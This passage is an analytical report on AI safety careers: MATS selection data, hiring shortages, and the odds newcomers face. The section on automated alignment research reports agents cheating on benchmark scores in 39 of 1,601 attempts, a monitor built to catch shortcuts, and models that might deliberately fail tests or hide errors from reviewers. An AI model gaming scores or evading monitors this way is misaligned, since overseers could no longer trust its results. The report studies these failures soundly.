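According to a table in the same analysis, mentors ranked 28.7 per cent of the applicants in the top fifth by score, or about 97 people. The analysis also claims that mentors ranked 60 to 70 per cent of the top tenth, which cannot be right because even 60 per cent of the top tenth would be more than 97 people.

The disagreement is partly because mentors want different things. The analysis found that interpretability groups put most weight on mathematics and research skills, while groups working on control and oversight valued software engineering and soft skills. A single score can't fully reflect all these priorities, so an applicant with a middling score may still be some mentor's best candidate.

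### What else helps an applicant

MATS also asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and compared their answers with a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that among the fifth of applicants who agreed most with the reference, mentors ranked 15.1 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent among the fifth who agreed least. The number of safety courses and programmes applicants had taken part in made almost no difference to whether mentors ranked them.

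MATS uses this question to find people who want to work on AI safety "for the right reasons". Agreement may also show that someone has read widely, which would make it reasonable to reward. But an applicant can learn the expected order without believing in it, and someone with a well-argued objection to it loses points. Other programmes select in a similar way. *Lateral workshop applications* says that reviewers decided to interview nearly everyone who could clearly state the field's priorities, and advised applicants worried about other risks that some of those risks fit better in neighbouring fields. Critics who call the field insular would have reason to examine these questions, which partly determine what opinions the next researchers hold.

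Some people inside the field have the opposite complaint. One critic on LessWrong claimed, without offering a measurement, that half of recent fellows could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. MATS's director, who also offered no measurement, called this incorrect but agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about whether a fellow can carry out research.

Connections help too. References from people at AI safety organisations predicted mentors' choices better than any other kind of reference. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that ninth-cohort fellows with such a reference also received slightly higher ratings from their mentors, averaging 7.65 out of 10 compared with 7.31 for the others. But the comparison covered only 86 people, and the reference had no additional predictive value once the reviewers' scores were taken into account. A part-time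 project is one way for an outsider to get such a reference.

About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of returning applicants and 6.2 per cent of first-timers. MATS attributes most of this gap to the earlier stages and says mentors did not see the two groups very differently. That understates the difference, because among people who reached mentor review for experimental research, mentors ranked 25.9 per cent of returning applicants and 14.6 per cent of first-timers, although the two groups had nearly the same average scores.

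Returning applicants may have improved or learned how to write the application. Those who came close the first time may also be more likely to reapply. MATS did not record which cohort they had applied to before or how far they got, so it can't tell which of these explanations is right.

### Why a useful test can look useless

For several cohorts, MATS gave applicants a timed programming test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with admission decisions and with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. In the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts, an admitted applicant had a higher score than a rejected one 70 to 78 per cent of the time. But among the fellows, test scores and ratings had correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores and ratings always rise together, and 0 would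 mean that scores don't help predict ratings.

MATS calls this a robust finding and uses it to argue for dropping the test. But mentors rated only the people MATS had let in, whose test scores are more similar than those of the applicants as a whole. A test can't explain differences in performance between people who scored about the same on it, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

To calculate the size of the effect in a simple case, suppose the correlation between test score and performance would be 0.5 if MATS admitted everyone.

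1. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that goes with the test score, which is 0.25. The other 0.75 comes from everything else.
2. Suppose the admitted group's test scores have only 0.4 of the applicants' spread. Variation depends on the square of the spread, so the test's part shrinks from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.16, or 0.04.
3. The part from everything else is still 0.75, which makes the total 0.79.
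4. The test's share is now 0.04 out of 0.79, or about 5 per cent. Its square root, about 0.22, is the correlation among the people admitted.

A test that would be quite informative about all applicants therefore looks weak among the fellows. Each cohort has only 57 to 71 fellows, so a correlation of 0.22 could easily look like zero by chance.

This is only a partial defence of the programming test. The three cohorts together have 198 fellows and a correlation of about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14, so even 0.22 is too high to fit the data. A spread of 0.4 is also an extreme assumption. It is about what would remain if MATS had admitted the top 8 per cent by test score alone, and MATS clearly used much else.

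Selection also lowers the correlation in a second way. Applicants with poor test scores could still get in if they had excellent research records, while those with neither strength were rejected. So among the people admitted, those with lower test scores tend to have better research records. If both skills matter, the better research skills partly offset the weaker programming, and the weaker programmers receive ratings as good as everyone else's. These effects could hide a modest link between programming and performance, but probably not a strong one.

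MATS has good reason not to use the test to choose between strong candidates. The test may still identify people who can't program well enough to do the work, but MATS hasn't been able to check because it hardly ever admits them. To find out, it would have to admit some applicants without looking at their scores. For winter 2027, MATS still planned a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for people applying to do experimental research.

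A research-taste test looked slightly more promising. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that one part of the test improved predictions of mentors' choices more than any other addition, raising the figure from 62.5 to 67.6 per cent among those who took it. The gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. It was also a gain in predicting whom mentors chose, and ratings of how well those people did were not yet available.

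### How much an application reveals

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* also compares mentors' ratings with applicants' education, technical background and, for later cohorts, reviewers' scores. Together with the programming test, these explained 8 per cent of the variation in ratings in the seventh cohort, 34 per cent in the eighth and 26 per cent in the ninth. The text's claim that applications explain less than 25 per cent in every cohort is therefore true only of the seventh.

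The percentages probably overstate how well MATS could predict the next cohort, because a model with many features will fit a small group partly by luck. The model for the seventh cohort seems to have used five features, and five columns of random numbers would explain about 9 per cent of the variation among its 57 fellows. The later models seem to have used nine features, and luck alone would explain 14 to 17 per cent. However, the models cover only the people admitted, and this range restriction lowers the percentages.

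The ratings are also a rough measure. Mentors score fellows on technical skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but fellows who score high on one usually score high on the others. A mentor who likes a fellow's work may be raising all four scores. Whether a fellow does well also depends on the project and the mentor, which can't be predicted from an application.

According to the analysis, MATS can at best hope to identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and the order among the top fifth is largely guesswork. MATS's director had said earlier that mentors' ratings of fellows were consistently rising, but the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth. Later fellows may still have been better, since mentors may expect more as the field advances, but stable ratings don't support the claim that selection has improved.

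Publications are a more concrete outcome. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, the reviewers' score for an applicant's earlier publications was the best single predictor of later ones. Selecting on that score is reasonable, but it favours people who have already had a chance to publish over beginners who may not have.

### What happens to the people turned away

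For summer 2026, 2,014 applicants received neither an offer nor a place on the waiting list. If the ranking near the top is as uncertain as MATS's analysis suggests, many of them must have been capable of the work. An applicant's result also depends on who else applies. *Capacity constraints make admissions processes less predictable* points out that in any admissions process with a fixed number of places, the same application can succeed in one round and fail in another.

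An applicant who collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations found that almost all the letters advise people to reapply. Nearly half recommend BlueDot's courses, which doesn't help someone who has already taken them. Some letters are only a few sentences long, but others are more useful. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, has seven versions of its letter for different reasons for rejection, and it invites overqualified applicants to apply as teachers. MATS sent one final-stage applicant long feedback on their work test, much of it written with a language model. Horizon invites its best rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington.

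A follow-up, *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons*, offers two letters that any programme may copy. Its author would like programmes to tell applicants when they narrowly missed a place and give specific reasons, but accepts that many organisations don't have the staff to do this.

Rejection seems to drive some people out of the field. *Evaluations* mentions several people its author had met who gave up on AI safety after MATS and another programme turned them down. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* describes a student who spent more than two hours applying for his university's introductory course, lost interest in the subject when the group rejected him, and went to work on ordinary machine learning. These are only a few cases, and some of the people who leave might not have stayed long anyway. But rejecting an interested student from an introductory reading group, which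 could often take more people, is harder to justify than rejecting someone from a fellowship with a limited number of mentors.

Early rejections can be a poor guide to a career. *Evaluations* is by someone OpenAI twice rejected for an internship without an interview. A workshop organiser also told this person that they were probably not good enough at mathematics. They later worked on the evaluation team that became METR. Beth Barnes, who led that team, had never reached the interview stage for an internship at a large technology company, and one AI laboratory had discussed firing her. Both told these stories after succeeding, so the stories show that selectors make mistakes, but not how often.

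Applying also takes time. MATS said that its first form for autumn 2026 would take one to two hours. If the summer applicants spent as long, together they put in between 17 and 35 hours for every offer made, not counting tests or interviews. A discouraged applicant who replied to *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* argued that applying has a greater downside for people who are already sending as many applications as they can manage, because each one takes the place of another.

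Programmes could save some of this effort by sharing what they learn about applicants. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that a fellowship write a letter of recommendation for promising people it can't admit, so that the next programme can spend less time assessing them. This would help applicants who narrowly missed a place, but it would also make programmes more likely to repeat each other's mistakes, since a good candidate overlooked by one would start at a disadvantage at the others. At present, someone misjudged by MATS can still get a fresh assessment from Astra.

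### What alumni careers can prove

MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, a high share for a programme that lasts a few months. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors thought only 41 per cent of the fellows they assessed in that cohort could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year. The figures are compatible, because alumni can also stay in the field as doctoral students or on grants, and many have had longer than a year to find a job.

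The more detailed figures on careers are less reliable. They come from the voluntary 2025 alumni survey, which had 123 respondents. It lists 94 per cent of the 18 respondents from one recent cohort as working at AI safety organisations and 100 per cent as working at frontier laboratories. Either the categories overlap almost completely or the responses were miscoded, so the table can't show how many alumni work at frontier laboratories.

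Even if the 75 per cent figure is accurate, it does not show how many of these people MATS brought into the field. MATS picks the strongest applicants and favours those who already share its priorities, so many of them would probably have entered the field anyway. In an earlier alumni survey, 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests they were already committed.

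MATS's director says the main aim is to get people into the field faster, and that the programme need not be the only reason they get a job. The earlier survey gives this some support. Ten per cent of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. If a few such cases account for most of the programme's value, the average alumnus's career is a poor measure of it. All of this evidence relies on people's guesses about what would have happened without MATS.

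A comparison with rejected applicants would be better evidence, but an evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety training programmes found that none had published one. The specialist proposes comparing people just above and just below the admission cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity. Since the two groups are nearly equally qualified, a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme. The method needs no experiment, because the programmes already have the scores and can look up most careers online.

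MATS could start by comparing the later careers of applicants who received offers with those of applicants on its waiting list. For summer 2026, mentors ranked all 189 people in the two groups, 126 with offers and 63 on the list. Suppose that in 18 months 75 per cent of those with offers work in AI safety, and 60 per cent of those on the list. The programme would then seem to have raised a borderline applicant's chances of working in the field by 15 percentage points, a much smaller effect than the 75 per cent suggests. With groups of this size, however, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way, so MATS would need to combine several cohorts.

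The comparison would still be imperfect. It would overstate the programme's benefit because mentors preferred the people who got offers. Some people on the list may also get a place when others decline, or join another fellowship, which would lead it to understate the benefit. It would also provide little evidence about the best fellows, because no one comparable was turned away.

The director has objected to a different proposal, choosing by lottery among the best applicants in one round. He argued that mentors are volunteers who want to pick their own fellows, that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that every cohort counts if powerful AI is only a few years away. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what earlier applicants went on to do, which would take no mentor's time and would not change any future cohort.

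## Why is the field short of people when newcomers cannot find posts?

AI safety organisations mainly lack experienced people who can direct research, manage staff or run an organisation, while most newcomers still need supervision. Each experienced person can train only a few others, so organisations can't grow quickly even with extra money and many applicants. AI agents may make it even harder for beginners to find posts, because these agents can already run some of the experiments that employers used to give to junior researchers.

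### Too few supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman conducted interviews for MATS with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The main problem technical organisations described was a lack of senior people to supervise juniors, even where there was money to hire.

An organisation with four senior researchers who can each supervise three people well has room for 12 juniors. If it receives a grant that would pay for 20, it can't take on the other eight unless it also finds three more supervisors or accepts worse supervision. It therefore looks for somebody who can choose a project and carry it out alone. If it hires that person from another safety organisation, that organisation now has a vacancy to fill.

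A bad hire wastes scarce supervision, so managers gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong endorsement from a respected colleague, than to credentials, interviews or publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A beginner therefore needs a reference from an experienced safety researcher, but can get one only by taking up such a researcher's time.

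Fellowships are the main way around this. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, or slightly more than one fellow per mentor. A fellowship can also serve as a long hiring trial. Over 35 per cent of the fellows in Anthropic's past cohorts later joined the company full-time.

Not all safety jobs at frontier companies are open to fellows. Some involve building safety methods into products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. That takes years of software experience, and the companies mostly fill these posts with engineers they already employ. Teichman also found that some larger organisations could have supervised more people but had no permission to add staff.

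His report summarizes impressions, with no counts of how many people said what. MATS also stands to benefit from the conclusion that fellowships matter. Because he spoke to employers, he could not tell a real shortage of good candidates from excessive caution about hiring them. To separate the two, someone would have to find out how well the rejected candidates did elsewhere.

"Experienced" can mean having only a few years of work. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that several leaders thought one to three years of relevant experience, plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship, could be enough. They excluded technical research, so this doesn't contradict what Teichman heard. The hardest people to find were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI.

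### Three types of researcher

MATS divides the people employers want into Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers. Iterators run experiments quickly within an established line of research, Connectors start new lines of research, and Amplifiers help others get more done. To detect models that deliberately fail tests, an Iterator might try 20 versions of an existing method, and a Connector might propose a different kind of evidence. An Amplifier might manage the project or explain the technical results to policymakers.

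In late 2025, technical employers mostly wanted Iterators. Typically, one Connector had founded the organisation around an idea and then hired Iterators to pursue it. But most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experiments. Demand for Amplifiers was already growing.

Teichman told a reader that he had not formally checked how well MATS's similar report from 2024 had held up. He thought the three types were still sound, though frontier companies now wanted Iterators with exceptional research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. His interviewees called this perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Three-month projects were often too short to show who had it. If the forecast is right, demand will move away from the skills that a short fellowship teaches best.

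### Shortages outside research

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews about three years of public writing on hiring in the field and adds some private information. The table separates the two.

| Area | What seems to be scarce | Published evidence | Unpublished or missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | People who know both technology and policy; experienced political operators | A 2023 post on hiring needs; a few of MATS's interviews | The newer data behind this claim are unpublished |
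| Operations | Heads of operations and chiefs of staff | Three forum posts from April 2026 on hiring difficulties | Five interviews with senior operations staff are unpublished |
| Grantmaking | People to assess proposals | Posts by current and former grantmakers, mostly from Coefficient Giving | Little is known about other foundations |
| Leadership | Possibly directors and founders | A 2024 survey about effective altruism as a whole | No systematic data on AI safety |

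Governance employers have a smaller pool to choose from because a job may require living in Washington or Brussels, a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. According to the review author's unpublished research, at least a few governance fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, possibly because too few applicants met the basic requirements.

Operations staff handle work such as contracts, pay and recruitment. Finance and legal staff can often come from outside the field, but employers want programme managers who already know it, and have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people with little interest in AI safety. An unfilled operations post can also keep researchers out of work, because an organisation without a capable head of operations may be unable to hire more staff.

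Generalist jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's expectations. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, BlueDot Impact's announcement of a careers event, similarly claims that research openings draw dozens of qualified applicants while other openings often draw only a few. The claim comes from two earlier analyses, so it is not new evidence.

Some of this shortage may come from where employers look. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claims that almost no pools of people with field-building experience exist outside the community. One reader called this astounding and pointed to the environmental, labour and religious movements, which have decades of practice at recruiting and organising. In reply to a similar objection, the author said such people exist but are hard to find. An employer who requires years of involvement in AI safety will miss most of them. The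 two sides disagree about whether the work needs that background, and no one has tested it.

The numbers are clearest for grantmaking, where between 30 and 60 people worldwide assess AI safety grants. If philanthropists give $1 billion in 2026, each grantmaker will handle an average of $17 million to $33 million. The teams are growing, and Longview Philanthropy's grew from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year. Some foundations have also hired beginners, such as Julian Hazell, who joined Coefficient Giving straight from graduate school. Critics say that such people lack experience of the political work they fund, but hiring them shows that an employer short of senior staff can choose to train juniors.

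The argument that the field is short of leaders is mostly guesswork. The review suggests that researchers sometimes take over an organisation out of duty, which fills the post and hides the shortage. Its author had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient Giving. Where the review agrees with Teichman, it is often repeating his claims, so the two are not fully independent sources.

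### What employers advertise

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected 69 openings from the hiring systems of eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6 per cent, about four jobs, counted as early-career, while 46 per cent had senior titles. An opening counted as early-career if its title contained a word like "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if it asked for no more than two years' experience.

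The 6 per cent figure is probably too low. Only 11 of the openings stated a minimum number of years, and AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) explains that a plain title such as "Research Engineer" stays unclassified. About half of the openings therefore gave no sign of their level, and some may have suited a beginner. The senior group includes anything with "manager" or "lead" in the title.

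The sample is also narrow. According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026), Goodfire, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research had 51 of the 69 openings, while Redwood Research and GovAI were missing. One large employer could change the result by advertising a few internships.

A broader source, 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), also found fewer entry-level openings than mid-level ones, but it found fewer senior openings as well. 80,000 Hours warns that employers often look for senior people without advertising, so the number of advertisements cannot measure demand for them.

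### How many fellows for each post?

A rough calculation gives an idea of how many newcomers compete for each new post. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. An estimate of the number of new posts can start from McAleese's figure of 1,100 people working in the field in 2025.

1. The growth rates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, 21 per cent for technical staff and about 30 per cent for the rest, average out at roughly 25 per cent a year. McAleese's totals of 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 imply a faster rate, 40 per cent.
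2. A field of 1,100 adds 275 posts in a year at the lower rate and 440 at the higher one.
3. In the best case, 2,000 fellows finish and the field adds 440 posts, which makes 4.5 fellows per post. In the worst case, 2,500 fellows finish and it adds 275, which makes 9.1.

About five to nine people finish a fellowship for every post the field adds. A larger share of them may find work than this ratio implies, because jobs also open up when people leave. If a tenth of the 1,100 left each year, there would be 110 more openings, and the ratio would fall to between 3.6 and 6.5 people per opening.

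Other gaps in the data make the ratio look worse than it is. Some people do two fellowships and may be counted twice. Students may go back to their degrees and others to jobs they never gave up. McAleese's count misses many people at universities and companies. Funding roughly doubled in 2026, so the field may be growing faster than 40 per cent.

This year's fellows are too junior for many of the new posts. They also compete with fellows from earlier years and with experienced people who never did a fellowship.

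Reports about former fellows look much more encouraging. MATS reports 75 per cent for its own alumni, and the review cites a less reliable figure of around 80 per cent for several programmes together. If 80 per cent of the 2026 fellows entered the field, they would add 1,600 to 2,000 people and more than double McAleese's total within about a year, which is faster than it has ever grown. Either the large new intake will do much worse than earlier MATS fellows, or his count misses many alumni who do safety work. Both are likely, since MATS is unusually selective and some alumni live on grants or study for doctorates.

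### Can AI agents do a junior researcher's work?

Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. AI agents could already write whole features of a program at some frontier companies. Senior engineers noticed and corrected bad designs, but juniors often accepted them, and somebody later had to rewrite the code.

For alignment research itself, the best evidence comes from an experiment at Anthropic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. One was deception, which here meant saying something the model privately knew to be false when under pressure. Another was sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel, for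 up to 48 hours, and repeated the same cycle:

1. An agent reads a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, then picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before seeing any results, so it can't change its reasoning afterwards.
3. A monitoring model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
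4. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the model on three to five tests and posts the result where all five agents can see it.

The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

Chen and colleagues combined the test results using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. A method that achieves 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the possible improvement has an ordinary average of 63 per cent but a geometric mean of 43 per cent. A method that achieves no improvement on one test scores zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

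The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on each of the ten problems, according to Anthropic's summary. For each problem, the top-scoring method also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field proposed methods for seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports 85 per cent for the agents and 20 per cent for people.

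That gap exaggerates the difference, because the people's 20 per cent is an average over six of them. Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, according to the same summary. The people also had one attempt each and could not see how it performed. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison for these reasons.

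An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours, although this leaves out the cost of the graphics processors.

Much of what the agents did was Iterator work. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods were variations on one published technique. Giving them an experienced researcher's idea to start from made no difference in a comparison of 30 runs with and 30 without. An employer who needs someone to try 150 versions of a known method can now use agents as a cheap alternative to a junior researcher.

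But people chose the ten problems, checked that the tests were sound and wrote the rules against cheating. Those rules were needed because the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in case it scored higher by chance. The tests covered only behaviour that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues also warn that stronger researchers than their 28 might have done better. The version on Anthropic's blog has a less cautious title than the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

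In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to raise the score of an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 on a simulated audit. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Because Sonnet 5 was aiming at the audit score itself, the result is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in real use.

### Fewer juniors, or more for each supervisor?

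In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the British AI Security Institute explain why success on measurable problems may not carry over to the rest of alignment research. They distinguish tasks with a clear test of success, such as writing code for an experiment, from "fuzzy" tasks that lack one. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as judging whether a photograph shows a bus. Others are hard to check because people's judgements tend to be wrong in the same direction.

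Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release involves several of these hard tasks. Researchers can't release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they have to judge how much a laboratory test reveals about it. They also have to combine evidence. Three independent tests that each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a hidden flaw will all miss it only once in a thousand cases, but the chance could be as high as 10 per cent if all three rest on the same mistaken assumption. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share assumptions.

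Training may also teach AI systems to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, because people reward work that looks right. Some mistakes will be ones a human colleague would hardly ever make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to keep making most of the important judgements in the early stages of automation, and the field already has too few people for that kind of work.

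Whether automation helps or hurts beginners depends largely on how it affects their supervisors' time. Suppose a supervisor has ten hours a week for junior researchers, and each needs one hour of help with code and two hours to discuss plans and results. She can take on three. If AI takes over the help with code, she has time for five. But if each junior uses agents to run twice as many experiments and the discussions take twice as long, she has time for only two.

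The Anthropic experiment shows how quickly the work of checking results can grow. Reading each of the agents' 1,601 short papers for 15 minutes would take one person about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. That person could instead read just the highest-scoring papers, but this works only if the scores can be trusted.

Chen and colleagues propose that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. A beginner could take part in this. Chen did the work as an Anthropic fellow, with two more experienced co-authors. But the example of one fellow at a company with its own frontier models doesn't show that most beginners could do the same. A fellowship could find out by giving agents to a random half of its fellows and recording how much of their mentors' time each group used.

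If employers replace junior researchers with AI agents, they may spend less time on supervision now but have too few supervisors later, since people usually learn to judge research by doing it. Someone who expects AI to take over most research within two or three years will not worry much about this, but it is a serious problem for anyone who expects that to take longer.

### Which remedies would create posts?

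Several of the remedies MATS collected would help employers choose between candidates. One is a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would take little effort and would help fellows who impressed a mentor few employers know. But mentors may hesitate to put weaknesses in writing, and if every fellow gets a glowing evaluation, the evaluations will be no more useful to employers than professors' letters.

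Employers disagree about how long they need to watch a candidate. Some want more time than a three-month fellowship gives them to see who can work without close supervision. Others have suggested four-week trials, which could screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Short trials suit an employer checking whether somebody fits a particular team, but they would be a poor way to identify future Connectors, because it may take months to tell whether their ideas are good.

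Better selection increases hiring only where employers leave jobs empty because they can't tell which applicants are good. Otherwise it only changes who gets the jobs. Placements in government offices and practice on large shared codebases teach skills that a solitary research project does not, but they have the same limit.

More supervision would create room for more juniors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* singles out research managers, who guide other people's projects and need not be outstanding researchers. If the organisation with four senior researchers hired one manager who could supervise six juniors, it could take on 18 juniors instead of 12. The review also favours programmes for people who already have long careers, but these work only if employers accept experience from outside the field.

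MATS (2026) has begun to train founders and field-builders as well as researchers, and now runs three fellowships a year. Founders can create new jobs, but a new organisation may take years before it can train anyone, while the extra cohort brings more fellows onto the job market within months. The expansion could therefore make competition for junior research posts worse for some time, unless many of the new fellows become managers or start organisations.

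## What should a young researcher weigh before entering?

A newcomer to AI safety has to decide whether to do a doctorate first, whether to work for a company that builds frontier AI, how narrowly to specialise and how long to keep applying. Most published advice comes from people who recruit for the field or are defending their own choices. The right answers also depend on how soon AI might take over the research and how long the newcomer could live without a salary.

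### A doctorate or a job

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, mainly gives the opinion of Adam Gleave, who did a doctorate and enjoyed it. He recommends one to people who want to become research leads, who think up projects, choose between them and supervise others. He thinks a doctorate is not the best preparation for most other jobs. In his view, someone who wants to run experiments well should join a good team as an engineer, because companies usually teach engineering faster.

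His main argument is that an adviser speeds up feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, so someone working alone can check her judgement only about twice a year. An experienced adviser can often see at once that an idea leads nowhere, so a student who proposes one every week gets feedback every week. The student also has funding for three to five years and, with a hands-off adviser, can work on almost anything, whereas an engineer at a company usually carries out somebody else's plan.

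*Why you shouldn’t do a PhD* answers that a doctorate takes three to seven years, depending on the country, and that employees typically see their managers more often than students see their advisers. It adds that AI employers care about good work rather than degrees, citing the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, who have no graduate degree. But those are two exceptional people, and Gleave has the impression that most research leads at the companies do have doctorates, though neither side has counted them.

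People also disagree about the quality of the training. One reader told Gleave that many programmes teach bad methods and obscure writing, and that some reward fraud. Gleave agreed that such laboratories exist and told students to question an adviser's current students before accepting a place. But he thinks even an ordinary doctorate teaches habits he often finds missing from safety research, such as comparing a method with a simple baseline and repeating an experiment to see how much the result varies. A doctorate does little to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety, so those in departments without safety researchers have to learn that elsewhere.

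A doctoral stipend is low but secure. Gleave says it feels like a pay rise to a new graduate but a massive pay cut to someone coming from industry. He suggests that people who take a company job first keep to a strict budget if they may want to return to university.

### Three years or fifteen

Gleave thinks it takes about five years to become a research lead, which makes a doctorate unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world sooner. A simple calculation shows how much the forecast matters. Suppose a researcher could start a job now and produce an average of one unit of value a year. If she instead spends five years on a doctorate, she produces half a unit a year during it, because courses and unrelated papers take up the rest of her time, and either 1.5 or 3 units a year afterwards. The figure of 3 comes from a commenter on Gleave's post, who suggested that a doctorate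 might triple the quality of someone's research. The other numbers are assumptions.

| Years in which her work can still matter | Job now | Doctorate, then 1.5 units a year | Doctorate, then 3 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 17.5 | 32.5 |

With three years left, she is still a student when they end, so she never benefits from the training. With 15 years, the doctorate is better if it makes her later work at least a quarter more valuable. The two routes are equal at ten years if she produces 1.5 units a year after the doctorate, and at a little over six years if she produces 3.

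The three-year total of 3 units for the job is often too high, because few people can start one immediately. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* says that moving into the field takes a year or more in the median case. Losing a year would reduce the total to 2 units. Doctoral applicants also have to wait. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in autumn 2024, notes that anyone applying then could not start until about September 2025. It recommends that even people who would prefer a job apply, since they may not find one quickly.

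Nobody knows which row of the table applies, and another of Gleave's readers pointed out that "within ten years" includes next year. If three years and 15 years are equally likely, the job averages 9 units and the doctorate averages 9.5 on the modest assumption or 17 on the other. The doctorate comes out ahead either way because the longer future contains more years of work. But a year's work may be worth more when time is short, for example because few others will manage to contribute. If it is worth more than about 1.7 times as much, the job comes out ahead on the modest assumption. Someone who finds Rodriguez's case for urgency convincing would probably put the ratio higher than that.

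*Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* puts more weight on whether the person suits this kind of work than on timelines. It makes an exception for very short timelines, partly because the most advanced models are harder to study at a university. It also argues that it looks like a mistake to start a doctorate before checking whether one could go straight into a job. A student can leave for a job halfway through, so the loss from guessing wrong is smaller than the table implies.

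### Working for a frontier laboratory

The companies that build frontier AI offer good pay, early access to their models and a chance to influence what happens to them. *Should you work at a leading AI lab*, a 2023 review by the career adviser 80,000 Hours, called such jobs among the best ways to gain useful experience in AI, but warned that some could do substantial harm. 80,000 Hours revised the review in 2024 because it had become more worried about the companies. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) summed up the new position as "it's complicated", since the answer depends on the company and the role. 80,000 Hours recruits for the field, and one of its biggest funders once gave OpenAI $30 million.

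Outside researchers now have better access to AI companies. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, but not to the designs of its models. OpenAI ran a trial with METR and Redwood Research, although METR said the company redacted some of what it could publish. A researcher at METR can therefore see much of what once required a job at an AI company, but the company still decides what to withhold.

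*Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises engineers not to join AI companies, even to work only on safety. It calls helping with frontier capabilities research one of "the gravest mistakes a person can make", and argues that most safety work at the companies "enables or excuses continued scaling" without solving the hard problems. The history of human feedback supports the claim that safety work can enable scaling, because this safety technique helped turn GPT-3 into a product. But the post gives no data to show that this is true of most safety work, and it assumes that frontier research brings extinction closer unless somebody has an ironclad method of alignment. Readers who doubt that assumption have less reason to follow the advice.

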